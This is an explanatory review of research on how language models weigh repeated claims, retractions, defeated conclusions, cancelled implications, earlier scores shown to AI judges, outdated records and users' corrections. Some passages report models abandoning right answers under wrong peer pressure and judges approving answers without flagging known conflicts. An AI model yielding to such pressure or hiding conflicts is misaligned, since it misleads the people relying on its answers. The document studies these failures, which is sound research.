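The models seem to give too much weight to a repeated table and too little to a second user named in the same table. Underweighting the second user is less clearly a mistake, because one user may have copied the other. In some settings, people also respond more to repetition than to the number of sources. According to *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase*, someone who hears a false detail repeatedly is more likely to report it later, however many sources repeat it.

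Source names still have some influence when a claim is repeated. The models usually chose an unattributed table shown twice over an attributed table shown once, but repetition had an even stronger effect when neither table had a source. Telling the models to assess each source's credibility and that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice" also reduced the effect of repetition. But only the largest Llama model's choices became consistent with the ranking it gave when nothing was repeated. The models answered with a single letter, so these results may not hold for a model that can first reason about who wrote what.

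### Repetition in other words

On the web, a repeated claim usually appears in different words each time. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, studied this with yes-or-no questions such as "Does caffeine improve long-term memory?" and passages from real web pages that argued for each answer. In one test, all the passages opposed the model's initial answer, and they were either different documents or paraphrases of a single document.

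All four models changed their answer more often with paraphrases (70 to 77 percent of cases) than with different documents (63 to 68 percent). Naphade concludes that repetition can persuade a model more than independent support.

However, the comparison may favour paraphrases. The collection contains fewer than five passages per side on average, while GPT-4o could rewrite one passage as often as needed. The test allowed up to ten passages, and the paper does not report whether both conditions had equal numbers. Different documents were more effective than paraphrases when there were only one or two passages, and the models that changed their answers needed fewer different documents than paraphrases to do so. The paraphrases could have caught up because there were more of them.

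In another test, the context already contained one passage for each side before Naphade added more. The models then changed their answers less often, and repetition had less effect. In Llama-3.1-70B, additional paraphrases soon had little further effect, while additional distinct documents kept more of their influence. This pattern was consistent only in that model, and in the smaller ones paraphrases still had more influence than distinct documents in some conditions. This matters for retractions because a prompt with a claim and its retraction also contains both sides. But Schuster's prompts also contained both sides, and repetition was still strong enough to reverse a preference.

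The order of the passages had a smaller effect. With one passage on each side, Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5 percent more likely to keep its initial answer when the supporting passage came first. An advantage this small would rarely change an answer, although Naphade describes early evidence as an anchor.

### Does repetition make a claim seem true?

People tend to rate a statement as more true after seeing it before, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. They distinguish it from the *mere exposure effect*, in which familiarity also makes something seem more likeable or important. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, tested for both in four models:

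1. The model played a social media user and responded to five feeds with four posts each. One statement appeared in every feed, and the other 15 posts appeared only once.
2. In the same context, the model then rated four claims from 1 to 7. One was the repeated statement and three were new.
3. Separate runs asked for ratings of truth, importance, interest and sentiment. The experiment covered 100 statements and produced 336,000 ratings.

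The table shows how much higher the models rated a statement when it had appeared in the feeds than when it was new.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues see a different pattern in each model. They find an illusory truth effect in Gemma, where truth ratings rose most, and a mere exposure effect in Qwen, where importance ratings rose even more. Llama has a slight truth effect and lower ratings on everything else. GPT-5-nano rates repeated statements as less interesting, and its changes in truth and importance ratings are too small to distinguish from zero.

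Gemma's effect may be less specific to truth than this suggests. The researchers also fitted a line for each rating that predicts the repeated rating r′ from the rating r of the same statement when new:

r′ = r + offset + (r − 4) × tilt

For Gemma's truth ratings, the offset was 0.87 and the tilt was −0.37. A statement rated 2 when new would rise to about 3.6, while one rated 6 would rise only to about 6.1. The offset for importance was 0.88, so a statement with a neutral rating of 4 would gain about as much in importance as in truth. The larger average gain in truth therefore depends on how the initial ratings were distributed.

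The experiment also compares five appearances with none, so it can't show whether the later appearances added anything to the first. A single mention may be enough, as Shnaidman's results on wrong answer options suggest. The model had also commented on or shared some of the posts, which may have affected its ratings.

### Training a model to discount repetition

Schuster and colleagues tried to remove the effect of repetition through *distillation*, which trains one model to reproduce the output of another. The teacher was the original Gemma-3-4B, and the student was a copy with a small set of trainable parameters. The teacher saw each pair of tables without repetition. The student saw the same pair both without repetition and with one table repeated, and had to match the teacher's probabilities each time. The training minimised this loss:

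L = 0.2 · D(teacher ‖ student without repetition) + 0.8 · D(teacher ‖ student with repetition)

D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they diverge. For two answers, where the teacher gives the first a probability of p and the student gives it q,

D = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Suppose the teacher gives the registry's date a probability of 0.70. The student gives it 0.68 without repetition but 0.40 when the other table appears twice. The divergence is about 0.001 without repetition and 0.184 with it, and the loss is about 0.147. Almost all of the loss comes from the repeated version, so training mainly pushes the 0.40 towards 0.70.

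The training data used newspapers and individual people as sources, while the test used governments and social media users. When a government source competed with an unattributed claim, the shift caused by repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.6 points, a reduction of 79.2 percent. The preference for the government source fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points, so about 72.5 percent of it remained. When a government source competed with social media users, the shift caused by repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points.

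These results come from combining the training with an instruction to assess each source's credibility, so they don't show the effect of training alone. The preference for government over social media users also rose from 3.4 to 9.1 points, although the training was meant to preserve it. The instruction is a likely cause. The method has worked in only one small model, and Schuster and colleagues don't know whether it works on more realistic documents.

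A model trained this way might also give less weight to agreement between independent sources, since after training, two users in separate tables had an effect closer to that of two users in a single table. Restating the current value just before the question greatly improved recall in *When Context Changes*, but a model that discounts every repeated statement could gain less from this.

### A single retraction against a repeated claim

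No published study of language models appears to have varied who issues a retraction or how often the retracted claim is repeated, so applying these findings to retractions is an inference.

A false claim may appear in many articles, while the publisher usually prints a retraction once. If a model treats the retraction as an ordinary competing claim, it could favor the false claim because it appears more often, even when the retraction comes from a better source. Research on people gives some support to this concern. *Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure* cites findings that people rely more on misinformation after a correction if they had seen it several times before. However, a retraction can rule out every copy of a claim at once, which an ordinary competing claim cannot do. If a model applies the retraction "any article giving the toll as 2 pounds is wrong", the number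 of articles repeating that figure should not matter.

Correcting some copies of a false claim may achieve little if others remain. In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) had models write articles from material in which six items gave a false account and two gave the correct one. Earlier articles then became part of the material for later ones. Removing the false details from those earlier articles hardly changed how often the next article contained the false claim, as might be expected with the six false items still in the prompt. The claim was never retracted, so the experiment does not show how models respond to retractions.

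A retraction could also carry less weight because of its source. If a government office publishes the wrong toll and a social media user corrects it, the source ranking suggests that a model would tend to believe the office. That may be reasonable, since a weaker denial should not completely cancel stronger evidence. But if the office retracts its own figure, both statements have the same source, so a preference for government gives no reason to choose the first, and the ranking can't be used to predict what a model would do.

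Shapira and colleagues provide the closest evidence on how the source of a correction affects models. In some of their questions, a source supports the right answer after the model has answered wrongly, so the source is correcting the model's own answer rather than withdrawing someone else's statement. Schuster and colleagues also compared claims labelled "User" and "AI Assistant". Smaller models tended to favour the assistant's claims and larger models the user's, though every Gemma model favoured the user's. A user might therefore have less success correcting an assistant's statement when the model is smaller, but the labels were attached to tables, not to turns in a conversation.

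Repeating the retraction is a possible remedy, and *Vaccination against misinformation* lists it among measures that may make retractions more effective in people. For models, Schuster's results suggest that placing the retraction in several separate passages may work better than naming more sources in one passage, which had little effect. Repetition could help a false retraction just as much as a true one.

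An experiment could test these inferences by varying the sources of the claim and the retraction, and how many times each statement appears. It would also need a control like Ding's, which applies the old value to a different subject, to show whether the retraction removed the claim's influence or only reduced it.

### Corrections that restate the falsehood

A correction such as "The toll is 3 pounds, not 2 pounds as stated above" repeats the old figure. Researchers once worried that such corrections would make people believe the falsehood more by making it familiar, known as the *familiarity backfire effect*. Evidence for it is scarce. According to *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, the only clear demonstration came from an unpublished study of a flyer that listed myths and facts about the flu vaccine.

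Ullrich Ecker, Joshua Hogan and Stephan Lewandowsky compared three kinds of correction in an experiment described in *Can Repeating False Information Help People Remember True Information?* (Shaping Tomorrow's World). Sixty undergraduates read pairs of news stories, and in half of the pairs the second story corrected the first. Some corrections gave only the new information, some said that it replaced an earlier report without repeating that report, and some gave both the old claim and the new one. The students then answered questions about the stories, and the false claim could influence their answers.

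The false claim had the most influence when the second story gave only the new information, and the least when it repeated the old claim alongside the new one. The researchers still advise against repeating a falsehood unnecessarily, especially to people who don't already believe it. An eye-tracking study, *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, also found that an explicit reminder of the false claim reduced its influence. Readers who saw the reminder also remembered the retraction better.

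One explanation is that a reminder brings the old and new claims to mind together, so the reader notices the conflict and revises the old belief. *Recalling fake news during real news corrections can impair or enhance memory* attributes this explanation to Ecker and colleagues. Timing may also matter, because the correction came after a delay in the studies that found no backfire effect.

A reminder probably wouldn't help a language model in the same way, because the old claim is still in its context and the model doesn't need to recall it. In a long document, though, restating the claim could help the model identify what the correction refers to. Restating the old value also adds another copy of it, and the results on repetition suggest that an extra copy could make that value more probable.

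Shnaidman's tests and the preference dialogues in *When Context Changes* suggest that, in some models, marking a claim as wrong or outdated also acts as a reminder of it. This evidence is indirect, because neither study compared two corrections of the same claim, one that repeated the old value and one that left it out.

Two versions of the toll prompt would provide that comparison. One would say "The toll given above is wrong. It is 3 pounds," and the other "The toll is not 2 pounds, as stated above. It is 3 pounds." If the extra mention of 2 pounds matters most, the second version should leave that answer more probable than the first does. If the main difficulty is identifying which statement the correction refers to, the second version should work better, particularly in a long prompt that gives the tolls for dozens of bridges.

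## Conclusions and judgments that rested on a withdrawn claim

A model can answer a question about a withdrawn claim correctly and still rely on that claim when the question is about something else. A four-sentence prompt shows the difference:

> The Tarrow Bridge is closed to lorries this week.
>
> So the brewery's lorry will cross the river at Stanwick.
>
> The statement that the bridge is closed was a mistake; disregard it.
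>
> Where will the brewery's lorry cross the river?

The prompt gives a premise, an inference from it, a retraction of the premise and a question about the inference. The retraction would directly address a question about whether the bridge is closed. The question about the lorry is harder because its wording closely matches the second sentence, which nobody has withdrawn. To answer well, a model has to recognise that the Stanwick route depended on the closure and say that the text no longer gives a reason for any particular route.

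The lorry might still go through Stanwick for some other reason, so the retraction doesn't make the conclusion false. The retraction also doesn't establish that the bridge is open, so a model that confidently answers "the Tarrow Bridge" has overcorrected.

An experimenter would need two controls. Asking the question without the first three sentences shows how probable "Stanwick" is when nobody has given a reason for it. Adding "The driver also has a delivery in Stanwick" shows whether the model keeps a conclusion that still has support. Without this second control, a model that dropped every conclusion after any retraction would appear to handle retractions perfectly.

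### Conclusions that depend on default rules

A conclusion is *defeasible* if it is reasonable given the available information but further information could overturn it. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, tested whether nine models revise such conclusions. They generated the problems automatically:

1. A program draws a network of things and properties and gives the things made-up names.
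2. It turns the links into sentences, such as "The Zibber is a Tool", and states a hypothesis.
3. It reveals one new fact at a time. After each, the model says whether the information so far supports the hypothesis, answering "yes", "no" or "unknown".
4. An algorithm works out the correct answer from the links revealed up to that point.

*Default problems* link general rules into a chain. For example, if tools are generally made of titanium and titanium objects generally sink, a tool called a Zibber should sink. The next fact might be that the Zibber isn't made of titanium or that it is an exception to the rule. *Inheritance problems* arrange categories in a hierarchy. A property of the top category passes down to everything below it unless a fact blocks it at some level, and a more specific fact can restore it.

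A *flipping section* is a series of questions about one hypothesis in which the first and last questions have different correct answers. The *anchoring rate* is the share of flipping sections in which the model's last answer is wrong and the same as its first. The table shows this rate for eight of the ten configurations tested. The last column covers the opposite error, explained below.

| Model | Anchoring, default | Anchoring, inheritance | Inert negative fact called "weakening" |
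|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 48.3% | 22.0% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.3% | 5.1% | 12.5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 39.6% | 63.5% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.9% | 6.8% | 83.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.9% | 33.8% | 49.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.7% | 4.7% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 3.2% | 0.4% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.0% | 0.3% | 7.1% |

The two configurations that reason before answering have the lowest anchoring rates on both inheritance and default problems. The most informative comparison is between Qwen3-32B with and without reasoning, because only the reasoning differs. The prompt told models to output a single word, so the other configurations had no room to work through the chain.

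A low anchoring rate doesn't mean that a model is accurate, because a model that keeps changing its answer will rarely end a section with the answer it started with. Llama-3.1-8B anchored far less often than Qwen3-32B on default problems, yet it answered only 48 percent of the easy ones correctly, compared with 79 percent for Qwen3-32B.

### Is "unknown" an error?

Sadhu and colleagues also compared how models respond to facts that support a conclusion they already accept and facts that defeat it. On default problems, GPT-5.1 answered correctly after 97.0 percent of the supporting facts and 3.5 percent of the defeating ones. They interpret differences like this as *confirmation bias*, the tendency to accept evidence for a belief and resist evidence against it.

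GPT-5-mini's results suggest that something else contributes. It answered correctly after only 20.3 percent of the defeating facts on default problems, but its anchoring rate was 2.0 percent. If it had kept saying "yes", it should have anchored more often. It may have switched to "unknown" where the benchmark expected "no".

That switch would often be reasonable. If the Zibber isn't made of titanium, the argument no longer shows that it sinks, but it could still sink for another reason. The right response is then contraction, which means dropping the belief that it sinks without concluding that it doesn't. The instructions for inheritance problems told models to answer "no" when a fact blocks inheritance, and GPT-5-mini answered correctly after 99.7 percent of the defeating facts in those problems. The instructions for default problems included no such rule. Sadhu and colleagues attribute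 the difference between the two kinds of problem to the greater variety of updates in default problems.

The instructions can't explain all the errors, since Qwen3-32B with reasoning answered correctly after 87 percent of the defeating facts on default problems. The anchoring rate is still better evidence that a model kept a defeated conclusion, because it doesn't count a change from "yes" to "unknown" as a failure.

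The researchers also asked whether each new fact strengthened, weakened or had no effect on the hypothesis. Llama-3.1-70B correctly labeled 85 percent of the defeating facts as weakening, but it gave the right answer about the hypothesis after only 15 percent of them, with "unknown" again counted as wrong. The researchers say models know that a fact weakens a conclusion and answer "yes" anyway.

Reversing the order of the two questions weakened the claim further. When Gemma-4-31B judged the effect of a fact first, it recognised 26 percent of weakening facts, down from 97 percent. Answering the hypothesis question first had apparently helped it label the effect. Sadhu and colleagues ran this check on six models, and the difference between supporting and defeating facts stayed about the same or grew in all of them. They did not run it on GPT-5-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, which showed the largest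 mismatches.

These problems test whether a conclusion survives the loss of its support, but they never explicitly retract a premise. "Tools are generally made of titanium" remains true even when the Zibber turns out to be an exception. The closest case to a correction has two experts, one described in the prompt as more reliable. If the less reliable expert undermines the conclusion and the more reliable one then contradicts that expert, the conclusion should be restored. If the more reliable expert speaks first, the other's later objection should change nothing. A model that always believes the later statement would therefore get the second case wrong, but results for these cases aren't reported separately.

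### Reacting to facts that change nothing

A model can also revise too readily. The last column of the table covers cases where the model already rejects the hypothesis and another negative fact arrives, so the benchmark's correct label is "no effect". Llama-3.1-70B labeled 83.9 percent of these facts as weakening.

That label is defensible in ordinary English, because a second reason to doubt something can make it less probable even for a reader who already thinks it false. The benchmark instead uses "no effect" whenever the verdict stays the same.

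Inheritance problems with several branches provide a clearer test. If the question is about one kind of tool and the new fact blocks a property in a neighbouring branch, the fact is irrelevant and the model has no reason to change its answer. But Llama-3.1-8B changed to a wrong answer after 36 percent of irrelevant facts in the easy problems and 32 percent in the hard ones. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 15 and 8 percent, and every other model stayed below 6 percent.

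Again, a model can rarely change its answers and still often be wrong. Gemma-4-E4B changed to a wrong answer after only about 5 percent of irrelevant facts, but it was right on 45 percent of these questions in the easy problems and 31 percent in the hard ones. It often kept an answer that was already wrong, which fits its anchoring rate of 63.5 percent on inheritance problems.

### Taking back a suggestion

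Speakers can also withdraw something they only implied. Suppose Bo asks Aya whether he can help, and she replies that Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks. Bo thinks she means he should buy them until she adds that Cai must have found time to do it by now. Linguists call the implied belief an *implicature* and the follow-up a *cancellation*.

In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) collected 271 such items and measured the probability each model assigned to the implied belief before and after the cancellation. They counted a model as recognising an implicature if it gave the belief a probability above one half, and as recognising a cancellation if that probability then fell by any amount. For comparison, groups of five people rated the same beliefs on a seven-point scale. Different people rated each item with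 the cancellation and without it.

The hardest items came from recorded telephone conversations. The table gives the highest accuracy reported for each measure.

| Items from telephone conversations | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the implicature | 60% | 78% |
| Recognised the cancellation | 84% | 92% |
| Recognised both | 40% | 72% |

The models came much closer to people at recognising cancellations than at both drawing the implicature and recognising its cancellation. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from missing the implicature, and a model that inferred nothing from Aya's remark has no conclusion to give up. The cancellation score is also lenient, because a probability that moved at random would fall about half the time.

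In a control, the researchers replaced the cancellations with explicit ones. In their example, the speaker adds, "to be clear, I'm not saying that you could help". This is close to a pure retraction, since it withdraws the suggestion without saying that help is unwanted. Accuracy rose, but it usually stayed below 100 percent except on the items about "some" and "all".

Some of the remaining failures may be reasonable, because withdrawing a suggestion should return a belief to its earlier level, which may already have been high. For example, saying that "some places" do something usually implies that not all of them do. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B favoured the "not all" belief in every such item even without seeing the sentence that implied it, so cancelling the implication should lower that belief less. However, many of the cancellations in these items say outright that all places do it,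 which is evidence against the belief.

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues conclude that models are better at maintaining beliefs than at changing them. On the telephone items, GPT-5.4 scored 96 percent when the follow-up was an irrelevant remark and 32 percent when it was a cancellation. But the scoring makes maintaining a belief easier, because after an irrelevant remark the model only had to stay on the same side of 50 percent. A model that ignored every follow-up would score 100 percent on the irrelevant remarks.

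The measurement is also coarse for GPT-5.4, because the researchers estimated each probability from ten sampled answers. If a cancellation lowered the model's probability of answering "true" from nearly 100 to 90 percent, all ten answers would still be "true" about a third of the time (0.9¹⁰ = 0.35), and the test would record no change.

### Finding the cause of an event

The students in Johnson and Seifert's experiments had to explain a fire from a series of messages. Software engineers now give language models a similar task: finding the fault behind a failure in a cloud computing system from its alerts and logs. Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on this task in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*. They compiled a list of 16 reasoning failures from samples of the models' written reasoning.

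One of the 16 failures is "failure to update belief", in which a model keeps a claim that later evidence or a software tool's output contradicts. The researchers had GPT-5 look for all 16 in 3,073 records of the models' work. Two researchers checked 30 of its assessments and found close agreement, but 30 records are too few to establish how reliably GPT-5 identifies any one failure.

The category is useful observational support because it came from attempts to diagnose faults rather than from puzzles designed to provoke the error. It can't be used to determine why a model kept a claim. The claims were also the model's own, and nobody retracted them. Keeping a claim may be right if the contrary evidence is weak, since an alert can be misleading.

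None of the experiments here uses a story like the warehouse fire to test how a language model answers questions that depend on the apparent cause after it has been retracted. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) adapts a different test from psychology, comparing the illusory truth effect in 1,000 people and 1,000 simulated participants, but that test involves no retraction.

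A direct adaptation of the fire experiment would need a new story, because models may have read about the original in training. It would also need the original's control, in which the closet is empty from the start. Each inference question should be asked in a separate context with its own copy of the story, because an answer that mentioned the paint could influence later answers in the same context.

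### Judges that see an earlier score

Developers often use a language model as a *judge* to rate another model's text. When the judge rates a revised text, its prompt may still include the earlier version's score. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects eight models.

Eight models each rated the same 20 texts on a scale from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers had picked the score at random from below the pass mark of 4, but the prompt presented it as genuine. Seven models gave lower ratings in this condition than when they saw no history. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1. Llama-3.1-8B's ratings hardly changed.

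These drops may not be errors. A low score from an earlier evaluator is evidence that a text is weak, although less so if the author has since revised it, and the models in the main experiment were not told to ignore the score.

GPT-4.1 rated one piece of creative writing 5 in almost every trial without any history, but usually 4 when the prompt included an earlier score. Whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9 made little difference. This fits poorly with the idea that the model was weighing the score as evidence, because a 1.0 should be much stronger evidence of a bad text than a 3.9.

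GPT-4.1 was the only model that Kapetanovic and colleagues instructed to disregard the earlier score. The table shows its average ratings of a single summary, including, for comparison, those it gave when asked for step-by-step analysis.

| Added instruction | No history | Earlier score shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Analyse each criterion step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
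| Disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision details | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

The instruction to disregard the history didn't reduce the drop, but it also raised the rating when there was no history, which complicates the comparison. With both the history and the instruction, the model's rating was 4.04, only about 0.2 points below the 4.25 it gave with neither.

Without the instruction, each additional point in the earlier score raised the new rating by about 0.27 points. The instruction removed this effect, but showing any history still lowered the rating. GPT-4.1 may have been reacting to the description of the text as a revision or second attempt, since the prompt always included that description with the score.

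The same instruction worked better when GPT-4.1 had to assign one of three compliance labels to marketing messages. The researchers took 219 messages that an earlier classifier had labelled correctly and showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label as the earlier result, which lowered its accuracy from 76.3 to 68.5 percent. When they told it to disregard the history, its accuracy was 74.4 percent with or without the wrong label. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 4.6, so the wrong label may still have a small effect.

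An instruction to disregard a score is less like a retraction than like a court's instruction to jurors to ignore inadmissible evidence, which may well be true. A model can reasonably still believe that the earlier score is informative about the text, but it errs if it uses the score after being told not to.

### Judges that see a replaced document

A judge may also have to check whether an answer relies on a document that is no longer in force. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with 48 internet standards that newer ones had replaced. Each question asked which document specified something on a given date, and the answer cited the old standard. The four judges saw the title, date and abstract of both documents, but the researchers had removed any sentence that mentioned the replacement.

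This is an update, not a correction, so citing the old standard was correct before the change. The researchers therefore included the same answers with an earlier date. Three judges accepted all 48 of these answers and Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly objected to three of them, so the judges were not simply rejecting anything old.

Another control used newer standards that amend an older one without replacing it. Given only the texts, the judges wrongly treated 6 to 9 of the 48 older standards as replaced, and in every such case the two documents had nearly identical titles. Similar titles also seemed to help the judges find real replacements. Gemma 4 26B caught 29 of 33 outdated citations when the titles were nearly identical and 2 of 15 when they differed. The judges may therefore have inferred replacement partly from how similar the documents looked.

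When the prompt included a line from an official record saying that the old standard had been replaced, the judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. They had little difficulty applying an explicit statement, but a simple lookup in the record would have done just as well.

The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced standards as "in force". They also varied how they presented this line. The table shows how many of these 24 outdated citations each judge caught.

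| Judge | Texts only | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | "In force", as an unverified note | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the faulty record than with no record. The judges still had some reason to trust it, because an official register is normally better evidence than a guess based on two abstracts. A correct record also stopped three of the judges from treating amended standards as replaced. "No replacement recorded" is a weaker claim than "in force" and should have influenced the judges less, but they caught only slightly more outdated citations with that wording.

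The warning works like a partial retraction of the record, since it withdraws the assumption that the record is complete without identifying a wrong entry. Given the warning, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude went back almost entirely to what they would have concluded from the texts, and their false alarms returned too. GPT-5.5 wrongly treated 8 of the 48 amended standards as replaced, compared with none when the record appeared authoritative.

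Once a judge learns that the record may be missing replacements, "in force" becomes weaker evidence for every standard, so relying more on the texts is a consistent response even if it raises more false alarms. Shah and colleagues argue that a judge weighing the record against the texts would have no reason to raise more of them, because the record was right about the amended standards. But the judge couldn't know which entries were right. Gemma's result is harder to defend, because even with the warning it caught only 5 of the 24 outdated citations, compared with 13 from the texts alone.

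When the "in force" line led the judges to miss an outdated citation, they almost always approved the answer without comment. The researchers later let them report a conflict between the record and the texts. Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 citations, so the original reply format may explain many of its approvals without comment. GPT-5.5 reported a conflict twice, Gemma three times and Claude never.

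## Corrections offered to a model that has already answered

Suppose a user asks a model what a driver pays to cross the Tarrow Bridge once every weekday for four weeks, at 3 pounds a crossing. The model counts 19 crossings and answers 57 pounds, and the user replies, "It's 60 pounds." The wrong figure is now in the model's own turn, the part of the chat that the software marks as the model's earlier output.

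Unlike the writer of the toll prompt, this user can contradict the wrong figure but can't withdraw it, because it rests on the model's working and not on the user's word. The model should therefore accept the correction if it is true and keep its answer if the working was sound. It can check which is the case, since four weeks of five weekdays make 20 crossings.

### The same note with and without the earlier answer

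Showing a model its earlier turn adds an answer, the reasoning behind it and a label that marks both as its own. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, separated these in one model, Qwen3.5-27B:

1. The model answered multiple-choice questions with four options, giving a few sentences of reasoning each time. Ni chose 100 questions that it had got right in only three to five of seven trial runs, and showed each with three orderings of the options.
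2. Ni asked the questions again with a note in which another participant named an option. If the first answer was wrong, the note named the right option. If it was right, the note named a wrong one.
3. Some notes gave only the option, and others added an explanation, which was true for the right option and false but persuasive for the wrong one.
4. Some prompts also contained the model's first reasoning and answer, either as its own previous turn or as another participant's worked solution.

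The table shows how many of the wrong first answers ended up right.

| What the model saw before the note | No note | Bare note | Note with a true explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.4% | 80.2% | 95.0% |
| Its own reasoning and answer | 8.5% | 23.3% | 71.4% |
| The same text, quoted from another participant | 15.7% | 44.8% | 80.0% |
| Its own answer without the reasoning | 29.6% | 43.9% | 89.7% |

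In the first row, nothing in the prompt showed that the model had already answered, so the note was a hint rather than a correction. When Ni reran the same prompt without a note, 21.4 percent of the answers changed because the questions were borderline and small numerical differences between runs on the hardware were enough to alter the output.

Even without a note, the model changed to the right answer less often when it could see its own reasoning. Ni therefore subtracted the rates without a note, using only questions with usable answers in all the conditions compared. After this adjustment, the bare note still corrected 40 percentage points fewer answers when the reasoning was visible (95 percent interval 15 to 64). The note with an explanation corrected 7 points fewer (95 percent interval −14 to 28), so the earlier answer may have made no difference there.

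A worked answer in the prompt is hard to overturn with a bare contradiction, and its label seems to matter less than its text. Quoting the reasoning from another participant lowered the bare note's effect by 32 points, compared with 40 points for the model's own turn. The correction rate was higher with quoted text (44.8 percent) than with the model's own turn (23.3 percent), but the intervals overlap widely, so this is weak evidence that ownership adds resistance to correction. Ni compared the two directly for right first answers and found no difference.

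Every prompt with an earlier answer ended by asking whether the model wanted to keep or change that answer, while the other prompts did not. The question appeared both with and without a note, so the subtraction removes its direct effect, but it may also have made the model more reluctant to follow a note. Ni tested this for right first answers by replacing the reasoning with filler sentences that gave no answer. The filler had no detectable effect on how often the note misled the model. Ni reports no such result for wrong first answers.

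A note from a different source or in a different position might also have worked better. In a separate experiment with wrong notes, attributing the note to a professor or the session organiser instead of another participant raised the error rate by about 10 points for bare notes and 25 for notes with an explanation, consistent with the source ranking that Schuster and colleagues found. A bare wrong note misled the model more often just before the answer (21.7 percent) than in the system message at the start of the prompt (10.9 percent). A wrong note with a false explanation misled it more often before the question (67.2 percent) than after the options (40.4 percent). Corrections normally come after the answer, where an explanation may be less persuasive.

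### Accepting true corrections and rejecting false ones

A low correction rate looks like stubbornness, but the same reluctance protects right answers. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, define a rate for each side:

harmful revision = P(final answer wrong | first answer right)

beneficial revision = P(final answer right | first answer wrong)

A model that never changes an answer has harmful and beneficial revision rates of zero, and one that accepts every claim scores close to 100 percent on both. Measuring only harmful revision would make the first model look perfect, and measuring only beneficial revision would favor the second. Subtracting the harmful rate from the beneficial one gives about zero for both models, since neither distinguishes true corrections from false ones.

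That difference, for Ni's notes, is only a rough guide because the two rates come from different questions. Ni keeps them separate for that reason.

| Note | Earlier reasoning and answer | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | Not shown | 80.2% | 27.6% | 53 points |
| Bare | Shown as the model's own | 23.3% | 1.9% | 21 points |
| With explanation | Not shown | 95.0% | 40.2% | 55 points |
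| With explanation | Shown as the model's own | 71.4% | 20.5% | 51 points |

Showing the model its earlier answer prevented many more good changes than bad ones when the note gave no explanation, but prevented both to a similar extent when the note included one. An explanation gave the model something to check its own reasoning against, and true explanations changed its answer far more often than false ones did.

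Qu and colleagues measured both rates in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions, then saw the answers of six simulated peers and answered again, with its first answer still in the chat. The peers gave no reasons. In the mixed condition, three peers chose the right option and the other three each chose a different wrong one. In the other conditions, all six agreed on the right option or on the same wrong one.

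| Model | Harmful revision, mixed peers | Harmful revision, all peers wrong | Beneficial revision, mixed peers | Beneficial revision, all peers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

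Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. They found that agreement on a wrong answer raised the rate of harmful revisions by 47.3 points, while agreement on the right answer raised the rate of beneficial revisions by 18.8 points.

The design exaggerates this contrast because the mixed condition already favours the right answer. Going from mixed to unanimous peers raises the right option from three votes to six, but raises a particular wrong option from one vote to six. The definitions also treat random changes unequally, because any change from a right answer counts as harmful, while a change from a wrong answer counts as beneficial only if it is to the right option. This matters for a model like Mistral-7B, which changed half of its right answers even when the right option had the most votes. Qu and colleagues add that the questions a model first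 got wrong are probably harder.

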